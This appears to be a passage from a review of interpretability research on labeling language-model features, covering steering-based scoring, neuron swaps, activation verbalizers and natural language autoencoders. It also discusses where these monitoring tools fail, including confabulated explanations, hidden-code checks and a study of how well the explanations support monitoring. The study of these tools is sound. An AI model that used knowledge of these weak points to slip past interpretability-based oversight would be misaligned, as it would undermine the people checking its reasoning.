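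The study's definition of firing also matters. Karne recorded only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that counts as silent could still have fired earlier in the sentence. The SAEs also set a feature to zero whenever its value is below a threshold learned for that feature, so some features counted as silent may have been just below their thresholds. A different feature, perhaps a more general one, may also have fired in place of the missing one, a possibility Karne leaves as a question for further work. If so, the model may still have represented the content in Serbian even though the labeled feature was silent, as with the S in "short".

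The pattern was similar with other labels and in smaller models. Labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a ratio of 1.36 between the scripts at layer 53. In Gemma 3 12B, the ratio reached 1.33. In the smallest version, Gemma 3 1B, it was 1.18 at the deepest layer tested. But at that layer, the features missed 54 percent of the Serbian versions and only 6 percent of the English paraphrases. Karne did not test the labels on models outside the Gemma family.

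The features still seem to respond partly to meaning. At layer 53, the selected features did not fire on about 95 percent of unrelated sentences, so firing on two-thirds or more of the Serbian versions is far from chance. Templeton and colleagues likewise reported many features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages, as the coffee feature in Llama does. But a feature may respond to a concept less reliably in another language than in English, and a label such as "political leaders" doesn't show whether it does. Karne warns that a feature labeled "deception" could have the same gap.

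Karne suggests that labeling pipelines could draw the top-activating examples from several languages, or flag features whose activity differs between equivalent texts. The study tests neither change, and using several languages would still show the explainer only text on which the feature fires.

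## Does a label say what the feature does to the model's output?

The earlier layers of a model determine when a feature fires, and the later layers use the feature to compute the next token. Most labels are input-side labels, which describe only when the feature fires. An output-side label describes how the model's output changes when someone turns the feature up or down.

Input-side and output-side labels can differ a great deal. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation when they turn it up. The text on which it fires has no simple description, and its input-side label had a detection score of only 0.6. The feature fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, which could include a sentence about a company scandal or a restaurant review. A good output-side label needs only the word "reputation", but to write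 a good input-side label, an explainer would have to work out what these passages have in common, which is roughly what the model's earlier layers compute.

### Steering a feature and scoring the effect

Paulo and colleagues produced output-side labels by steering each feature, which here means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. They took passages in which the feature fires, cut each one off at the first token where it fires, turned the feature up, and recorded which next tokens gained the most probability. Llama 3.1 8B read ten of these cases and wrote a short label. In one example from its instructions, a feature raises the probability of "4", "10" and "40" after the words "Given 4x is less than 10", and the label is "numbers".

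They graded the labels with a method they call intervention scoring:

1. Take 30 other passages, cut off in the same way.
2. Let the model continue each passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up.
3. Show the scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, each text, followed by a statement that it contains "an amplified amount of" something. Record how probable the scorer finds the label as the missing words.
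4. Subtract the result for the normal text from the result for the steered text, and average over the passages.

As a formula, the score is

S = Eₓ[ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ]

Here x is a passage, z is the label, i is the steered text, g is the normal text, and E is the average. If the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.02 after the steered text, the label is 20 times as likely after the steered text, so that passage contributes log 20, or about 3. The subtraction largely cancels out differences in how common the labels are as phrases.

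The score would be easy to inflate by steering harder. Almost any direction, if the push is strong enough, will make a model repeat one token forever, and "the word 'the'" would then be an excellent label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same strength, which they measure by how far the steering moves the model's next-token probabilities. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

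D = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t, where p(t) is the token's probability without steering and q(t) is its probability with steering. If the model gives two tokens a 50 percent chance each, steering that changes the split to 81 and 19 percent has a divergence of 0.24, and steering that changes it to 90 and 10 percent has a divergence of 0.51. For each feature, the researchers adjusted the steering strength until the average divergence was within about 10 percent of a chosen target.

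The experiment had two controls. The first was an SAE with random directions, which tests whether any direction would produce text that is easy to label. The second kept the trained SAE but shuffled the labels among its features, which tests whether steering makes any label more probable. Real features with their own labels scored clearly higher than both controls, especially with stronger steering. The effects of random directions were hard to describe even in late layers, where real features had their highest scores.

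At layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The fuzzing score grades a feature's input-side label, and the intervention score grades its output-side label. So the result suggests that some features with poor input-side labels have a clear meaning on the output side. It doesn't show that a good input-side label gets the feature's effects wrong. The pattern was weak, and it did not appear in layer 41 or in early layers, where nearly all features had low intervention scores.

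### Swapping a neuron's value

A different test avoids artificial pushes altogether. Huang and colleagues, who had found that GPT-4's best neuron labels often failed to predict when the neurons fired, also tested whether the model uses those neurons for the concepts in their labels. For a neuron labeled "years", the test works as follows:

1. Choose a task that the model always gets right and that depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with "2024".
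2. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
3. Run the model on the 2023 prompt again, but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one.
4. Check the answer. If the neuron supplies the year, the model should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024", the neuron does not supply the year in this task.

The replacement value is one the neuron takes on a real input, so the test can't exaggerate the neuron's influence by pushing it beyond its usual range.

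The researchers tested labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, which covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27 percent of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, choosing the right verb tense and naming capital cities. Swapping a single neuron rarely changes an answer, so they swapped groups of neurons at once. They compared neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels with neurons chosen at random and with neurons chosen directly for being active on the relevant words and inactive elsewhere.

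The neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by their activity. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons whose activity best matched the concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

The model's neurons therefore did carry these concepts, but the labels did not identify which neurons mattered. The comparison somewhat favored the active neurons, because the researchers chose them using the test inputs. A failed swap is also evidence only about the task tested, and a neuron labeled "years" could matter in another task. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer as expected from its label, so anyone who used these labels to choose which neurons to edit would do little better than picking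 at random.

### Writing labels from the promoted tokens

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to write output-side labels with less compute. Neither requires searching a corpus for text on which the feature fires.

The first, vocabulary projection, uses the matrix that a language model applies to its last activation to produce its output. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying by it gives each token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Vocabulary projection applies the model's usual rescaling step to the feature's direction and then multiplies the result by this matrix, without running the model.

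For example, suppose the direction is (1, 0.5) and the rows for "war", "peace" and "the" are (2, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.2). If we ignore the rescaling, "war" gets a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, "peace" gets −1, and "the" gets 0.1, so the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". The explainer, GPT-4o mini, reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label. The score calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, which may be why the labels were worse for features in early layers.

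The second method, token change, includes those layers. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and record the logits at every position. They run it again with the feature fixed at a high value and average the change in each token's logit over all positions. The explainer reads the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most. For all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B, token change needs about 390 times less computation than collecting strong examples from a modest corpus, and vocabulary projection about 140 times less.

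Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for thousands of SAE features and neurons in four models. To check whether a label described the inputs that activate a feature, they had another language model write five sentences that matched the label and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the matching sentences activated the feature more on average. To check whether it described the feature's effect on output, they steered the feature on open-ended prompts such as "I think" and did the same for two randomly chosen features. A judge model then read the three sets of text and picked the one that fit the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

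For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, labels based on strongly activating examples passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for labels based on vocabulary projection and 55 percent for those based on token change. Labels based on strongly activating examples usually did better than the other two kinds on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, they passed the input test 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for vocabulary projection and 74 percent for token change.

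Combining evidence about a feature's inputs and outputs gave the best results overall. On Gemma, combined labels scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method on both tests. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once worked better for the input test, while joining finished labels end to end worked better for the output test. For the Llama neurons, however, one method that uses more compute beat every combination on the input test. It writes several labels from examples that strongly activate the neuron and keeps the best one, and its labels passed 90 percent of the time.

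Both tests are lenient. A label that is far too broad can pass the input test, as it can in detection with random snippets. A vague label can pass the output test if the two other features are about something very different. The pass rates are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for deciding whether a particular label is right.

The combined labels are most useful when the two sides differ. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance (the input side) and promotes words about war (the output side), so a label for either side alone would miss the other. Together, the two sides suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When the researchers read both labels for 100 features, the labels were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For 23 features, the labels described different aspects that fit together, and for another 23,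 the output-side label was a more general version of the input-side one.

Output-side labels can also help find inputs that activate features that never fire in the available corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and built prompts for them from the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. They got 62 percent of the features from the main stream to fire, but only 9 percent of those from a different part of the layer. Most often, a prompt containing only the start-of-text marker and one token was enough. Because the method depends on the vocabulary, it may work poorly for features that no list of words describes well, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

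### Labeling both ends and the link between them

Separate labels for a feature's input and output still don't explain how the two are related. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an AI agent that writes three labels for each feature, covering what makes it fire, what it promotes, and how the two are linked. In the paper's illustration, a feature fires on words such as "cat" and "kitten" and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". According to the third label, mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate language.

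The agent grades each label and revises those that score poorly, for up to ten rounds. The input score combines how often the feature fires on prompts that fit the label with how often it does not fire on prompts that nearly fit. The output score is the share of the total increase in logits that goes to tokens that fit the label, minus a penalty for any of those tokens that the feature suppresses.

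Suppose a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The label "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. The label "adjectives" covers the same 5 points but loses 1 for also covering "fierce", so it scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. A language model scores the link from 1 to 5.

On features from Gemma 2 2B, the table compares DAFI with token change and with SAGE, the earlier agent that proposes and tests several input-side labels. The last row shows a general-purpose coding agent with the same goal and no spending limit, tested on 25 features instead of 100.

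| Method | Input score | Output score | Link score | Language-model tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3% | – | – | 796,000 |
| Token change | – | 27.8% | – | 4,840 |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 758,000 |
| Coding agent | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13,296,000 |

DAFI beat SAGE by 13.1 points and token change by 38.9, but it refined its labels against the same scores that Liu and colleagues used for the comparison. Token change writes its label in one attempt, at less than one percent of the cost, so part of the 38.9-point gap comes from DAFI's repeated attempts. DAFI can also switch to different steering prompts when an output-side label scores poorly, so the score may improve because the evidence changed. SAGE is a closer comparison because it also revises its labels, although the penalty for firing on near misses comes from a different method.

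DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the labels and did most of the grading. GPT-5.6 Sol regraded them and agreed with the original grades on 87 percent of the pass-or-fail decisions for output-side labels and 80 percent of those for links. Two researchers also rated the links for 40 features without seeing DAFI's scores, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those scores.

Of 250 features, 215 had input-side and output-side labels that both passed. The two labels had the same core meaning for only 29 percent of these features. For 64 percent the meanings were different but related, and for 7 percent the researchers found no supported connection. The table gives an example of each, plus a second example of different but related meanings.

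| The feature fires on | It promotes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Same meaning |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Related |
| The word "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" | Related |
| The word "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" | No connection found |

The inputs and outputs differ for 71 percent of the features, but many of these differences are mild. A label about tourism would mislead few people about a feature that promotes the names of holiday destinations. The feature for "alone" is more worrying, because "isolation" accurately describes its inputs, but a reader who saw only that label wouldn't know that the feature pushes the model towards words of disgust. The percentages also depend on how the researchers separated the same meanings from related ones, which may be why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a higher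 share of similar pairs.

### Do better labels go with better steering?

If input-side labels described a feature's effects well, SAEs with better label scores should be easier to steer with. Wang and colleagues compared 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.3 between label quality and steering score. They measured label quality with an input-side test similar to detection. For steering, a judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text that mentions the concept constantly but is gibberish scores 0.

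A correlation of 0.3 means that if we pick two of the SAEs, the one with better labels is also better for steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was 0.54 for the SAEs with about 50 active features per token and slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, in either direction, without using the labels. The average steering score rose from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.17 to 0.40 on Qwen 2.5 3B, though both are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The percentage gain from this selection was almost uncorrelated with label quality (−0.07, 95 percent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07).

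They conclude that good labels are irrelevant at best for the features that steer best, but their result doesn't establish this. An SAE can have a large percentage gain because its original steering score was very low, so the analysis doesn't show whether label quality is related to the steering scores after selection. It does suggest that an input-side label is a poor guide for choosing which features to steer.

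Output-side labels may be a better guide to a feature's effect on the output. In a test with 500 pairs of concepts and features, Liu and colleagues had a language model use DAFI's labels and scores to judge which features would steer well. Steering with the chosen features scored 23 percent higher than steering with all of them, averaged over stricter and looser selections. The average score with all the features was 0.14, so even the chosen ones steered weakly.

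### Effects that come from the push

Steering shows that changing a feature can change the output, but not that the feature normally has this effect. One reason is that strong steering can set the feature to values it never reaches on its own.

Suppose each unit of a feature's activation adds 0.1 to the logit for "reputation", and its activation is normally about 3. If the word's probability would otherwise be 0.1 percent, the feature raises it to 0.135 percent, a change few readers would notice. If a researcher sets the activation to 60, the probability rises to 29 percent, and the model brings up reputation constantly. The label "makes the model write about reputation" is true of the experiment, but in normal use the feature has almost no effect.

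In this example, the strong push at least exaggerates a real effect. In a real model, the later layers may respond completely differently to values outside the usual range. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried raising their target KL divergence from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 1. The output test gave similar results, but the text became more degenerate. They returned to the lower values because the stronger steering no longer reflected how the model would probably behave.

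A feature could have a high intervention score even though its normal activations barely affect the output. Holding the KL divergence fixed doesn't solve this problem, because it makes features comparable in how much they change the output by pushing those with little natural influence much harder to reach the target.

The text in which researchers steer a feature also matters. Paulo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues steer in passages where the feature fires. Token change uses random passages, and the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues uses short openings such as "I think", where many features would normally be inactive. An effect in these texts shows what the feature could do, but the model may never use the feature there.

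The effect may also come from disturbing the model at all, and have little to do with the feature's direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested this on attempts to stop language models from revealing personal information. They trained three models on invented medical notes that contained names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each kind of information, at three layers of each model, they looked for the feature that, when suppressed, most reduced the probability of the correct details, which gave 36 cases.

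By the usual standard, a clear drop in that probability, 17 of the 36 cases looked successful. Lee and colleagues then replaced each feature's direction with a random one, with a push of the same size on the same tokens. They required the feature to have at least five times the random direction's effect on both the probability and how far the correct tokens fell in the model's ranking. Only one case passed, and only three passed when they lowered the requirement to twice the effect.

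At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the random directions reduced the probability more than the selected features did for all four kinds of information. For names, all 20 directions from other features in the same SAE also reduced it more than the selected feature did. Someone who saw only the drop in probability might label the selected feature "personal names", although a change of that size in nearly any direction would have lowered the probability too.

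The only case that passed was for names at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering there changed the model's accuracy on three general tests by at most one point, while accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points in two of the failed cases. So steering can have specific effects, and this kind of control can detect them.

Paulo and colleagues found that random directions did not produce effects that were easy to label. Their findings need not conflict with these results, because the experiments measured different outcomes. Any disturbance can make a model worse at recalling an exact phone number, but a random push is unlikely to make it write consistently about one topic. Random controls are therefore especially important for claims that suppressing a feature removes an ability.

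The results from Lee and colleagues may also depend on how strongly they steered. They subtracted twice the feature's contribution, which reverses its direction. The feature never produces this state itself, because its value can't go below zero. The study used small SAEs trained on medical notes, so the failure rate may not apply to other SAEs or tasks. But Ronge and colleagues also found steering fragile in their study of the coffee feature.

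Setting a feature to zero where it fires is closer to a test of its normal role than pushing it to an extreme value, since the feature is often zero anyway. But this can mislead when two features partly cancel each other, because removing one leaves a large error. Swapping in the feature's values from other real inputs also avoids extreme values, but a single feature may then have too little influence to change an answer, as Huang and colleagues found with neurons.

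## Can a feature be named without its strongest examples?

Some methods for describing features and activations don't use top-activating examples. Vocabulary projection is one, although an explainer still has to interpret the resulting tokens. Other methods use the connections between neurons, or have a language model describe activations in words. Human concepts enter these methods too, but at different points.

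### Reading the connections

The best-known attempt to read a neuron's role from its weights was made on an image model. In 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published studies in the online journal *Distill* about curve detectors, neurons in Google's image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. The weights show that neurons in earlier layers excite a curve detector if they detect lines and smaller curves along its arc, and inhibit it if they detect curves facing the opposite way. The researchers then set the weights of another network by hand to follow this account, and its neurons responded to curves much as the originals did.

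Rebuilding a neuron is a harder test than scoring its label, because a wrong account of the weights would probably produce a network that behaves differently. But a large weight from an earlier neuron is informative only if we know what that neuron detects, and people often learn that by looking at the images that activate it, so the method still depends on examples for the earlier neuron. Curves also suit this approach because people already have the concept and can draw one. A language model's features depend on many more inputs, including information from other tokens, and nobody can draw most of the concepts involved.

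### Having a model describe its own activations

Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, use a language model as a verbalizer, a model that takes an activation itself and describes it in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model under study on a text and store its activation on the last token.
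2. Give a second copy of the model a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and insert the stored activation into the copy's own activations.
3. Let the copy complete the prompt.

The copy doesn't need training, because both copies use the same kind of activations. But the person writing the prompt has already chosen the concept, so a prompt that asks for a city will probably produce a city's name, whatever the activation contains.

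Later methods train the verbalizer. Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in 2025. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that receives activations at placeholder positions in its prompt, along with a question in ordinary language. Its training includes activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know, for instance because an earlier instruction in the conversation determines them. Human concepts enter through both the training questions and the user's questions.

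*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores of oracles trained for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also gave confident false answers. Asked why the model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question gives an oracle something to build a plausible answer around, so a false answer can be hard to recognize. The researchers used a minimal training recipe, which probably made both problems worse.

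### Could the text alone give the same answer?

A verbalizer is supposed to reveal something about the model that a person could not get by other means. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about simple facts, such as a country's currency, which they also gave to a language model that had the input text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the model under study and the verbalizer, a trained verbalizer answered 64 percent correctly on average and Patchscopes 38 percent. Llama also answered 64 percent correctly from the text alone. Ministral 8B did better from the text alone than with either method.

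The verbalizer may just be recovering the text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to do that, then had a language model answer questions from the rebuilt text. On most kinds of question, this worked about as well as the trained verbalizer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the same problem, which it calls text inversion, as a major frustration in evaluating oracles. To discourage it, the paper uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to split a model's written reasoning in two and choose a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations.

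Li and colleagues also tested the verbalizers on facts that only the model under study had learned. They trained that model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and confirmed that it had learned them. The verbalizers had not seen the biographies, and neither Patchscopes nor the trained verbalizer answered any question correctly.

The researchers then did the reverse, training the verbalizer on the invented people and leaving the model under study unchanged. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the activations came from a model that had never learned these facts. The trained verbalizer used its own knowledge and was right 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. These were small models and mostly factual questions, so larger verbalizers may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a correct description need not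 come from the activation.

### Labels from a feature's direction

These verbalizers describe whole activations. To label one SAE feature, researchers can insert the feature's direction instead, as SAEExplainer does. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) independently developed a similar method in *SAEVerbalizer*. They add the direction to the activations on the last four tokens of a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:", and train only the layers after the one where they add it to write the label. The verbalizer receives no example texts.

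The verbalizer still depends indirectly on the strongest examples, because it learns from Neuronpedia's labels, which an explainer inferred from those examples. Before using these labels, Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features of Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5 percent of all the features checked.

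Meng and colleagues used another language model to filter out poor labels, then trained the verbalizer on up to 48,000 of the rest. In their best setting, the verbalizer's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 percent of new features that met the training standard, compared with 1.6 percent before training. The agreement test is lenient, since it accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference. Agreement was lower in late layers, at 27 percent or less for layer 53 on the same kind of test set.

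The test features had also passed the filter, so these results cover only features whose strongest examples already led to a sensible label. The verbalizer will also write labels for features whose examples make no sense together. A method that doesn't use the examples would be most useful for these features, but the agreement test has no reliable label to compare against.

The verbalizer can do more than repeat Neuronpedia's wording. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest activations are always on the word "forever", and the verbalizer labeled it "forever". When Meng and colleagues inserted a feature for river names together with one for overflowing, the verbalizer's label was "river overflow". They selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often the verbalizer produces such labels.

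### Rebuilding an activation from words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, train a verbalizer without reference labels or questions for each activation. The verbalizer describes a whole activation on one token, so its output covers whatever the model represents there and doesn't name a single feature.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, called an explanation. The reconstructor, a copy with the later layers removed, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, the loss is

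loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 beforehand, so training ignores how large the original activation was. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance of the activations from h̄ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

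The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from the explanation. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a sequence of separate words and the error can't pass back through them. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations. If the reconstructor's squared errors for three of them are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the third less likely. Both models learn at the same time.

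The loss doesn't require readable English. In early experiments where both models began as plain copies, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train both models on summaries first. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginning of a text and summarizes what a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting far from its starting point.

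Human concepts enter mostly at the warm start. Opus 4.5 writes the summaries from the input text, without access to the activation. It is prompted to say what the language model must be "thinking about", with suggested kinds of features to consider, such as grammar, genre and the direction of an argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through later training. A fluent account of what a model is "thinking about" is therefore partly a product of the warm start, and its fluency is not evidence that it is true.

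Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different warm starts had similar reconstruction accuracy but gave explanations that differed in plausibility. If this result holds, a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) doesn't show which explanation to believe.

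The explanations have some connection to what the model computes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, the word the model later used as its rhyme. They edited the explanation to mention a mouse instead, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the intervention worked only about half the time. Because this is a steering experiment, it shows that the direction can change the rhyme but leaves doubt about how much the direction normally affects it.

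The reconstructor might also be relying on a code hidden in the wording. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, an explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", although the text contained nothing like it. Readers can easily catch such errors by checking the text, but claims about the model's reasoning could be just as wrong, and there is no text to check them against.

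Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims and compare each with the source text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records had the right subject but named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Recurrence doesn't confirm a claim, though, because nearby activations can be so similar that the verbalizer repeats the same error.

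The reconstructor can serve as a rough check on single claims. If a claim describes the activation correctly, deleting it from the explanation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge any one claim. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim.

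Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Their judge, another language model, counted a claim as unsupported if the source text neither stated nor implied it. They also had the judge use only the explanation to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted | True continuation picked |
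|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The share of unsupported claims may overstate the errors, because a claim about what the model expects next can be true of the activation without following from the text. The second test is also easy if the wrong continuations are about other subjects, because the topic alone is then enough to pick the right one. A harder test compared explanations of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". On this test too, explanations became more informative with training.

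When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, false claims and writing defects in the explanations increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. The two groups used different judges and definitions, which may explain the difference, but neither found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

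In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged accurate. When they used it throughout training, the explanations became vague. One explanation had placed a Korean-language event at the wrong universities, and its replacement mentioned only a "likely university setting". Using the reward for only the last 50 rounds of training made the claims more accurate with little loss of detail. The judge is told to give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because nobody can check them. The reward therefore doesn't directly train the claims that matter most for questions about goals.

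### Identifying an activation without describing it

Training can reward an explanation for a false claim that helps the reconstructor. If a passage is about one Korean king and the explanation names another from the same dynasty, the wrong name still points the reconstructor towards activations for Korean royal history, which lie near the right one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation faithfully. For this reason, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

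*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the explanations from one released autoencoder. The test uses the autoencoder's reconstructor to compare candidate explanations against the real activation, which gives it an advantage over any human reader. The explanation of an activation beat explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same explanation with one claim made false, the original won only 60.2 percent of the time (n = 35, standard error 6.7 points). That is about one and a half standard errors above chance, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

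This is a draft by one author with a small sample, and the "true" explanation was the verbalizer's own output, which may already contain errors. The false claims concerned only the content of the conversation, so the test does not show whether explanations are any more reliable about the model's plans or intentions.

An explanation can also be true and informative but get no reward. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the other two average to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation. The explanation gets no reward because it doesn't help the reconstructor choose a single best guess. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor remove noise from a corrupted copy of the activation, where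 ruling out candidates does help. They report that it kept most of the gains in useful information while false claims grew less.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar gap between reconstruction and usefulness in Qwen3 8B. They tested whether explanations revealed how the model had reached an answer to a math problem, and when an unnamed author had written a passage. The explanations did better on both tests during the first 100 rounds of training and then got worse, while reconstruction kept improving.

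Their study also addresses Li and colleagues' question of whether verbalizers add anything to the text. They asked Qwen3 8B to infer a writer's age group, native language or historical period, either from the text or from explanations of its own activations. With nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model was more accurate with the explanations. This goes beyond what Li and colleagues found for earlier verbalizers, but the study has not been independently replicated, and one of its two researchers works at Anthropic. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate from the text alone, so for these questions a stronger model could replace the verbalizer.

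Predicting behavior is a harder test because the text doesn't contain the answer. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues (2026) on predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt.

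## Does naming a feature always depend on input and output?

Every labeling method described so far relies on text at some stage, even if only in the labels or summaries used to train a verbalizer. Whether a feature can be named without knowing its inputs and outputs depends on what "input and output" means and on what counts as depending on them.

### Two senses of input and output

A feature has its own input-output behavior. The input text determines how strongly the feature activates, and that activation changes the probabilities of the next token. A whole model also has input-output behavior in the broader sense of how it acts in a situation, such as whether it follows an instruction or refuses a request.

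Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' emails. One feature fires on requests for refunds and makes words such as "refund" and "reimburse" more likely, which is enough evidence to label it "refunds". That evidence doesn't show whether the model grants refunds readily, refuses most of them, or gives in when a customer threatens to sue. To find out, someone has to give the model such emails and read its replies.

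Someone could read a thousand of a model's replies, learn exactly how it handles refunds, and still not know which feature responds to refunds. A label such as "refusing refunds" describes something the model does, so it would need evidence of both what the feature responds to and how the model behaves.

### Suggesting a label, confirming it and making it true

A feature's own behavior can suggest its label, confirm it, or make it true, but the same thing need not do all three. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream of a snake biting its tail suggested the ring structure of benzene to him. Experiments confirmed the structure, and the arrangement of the atoms makes it true.

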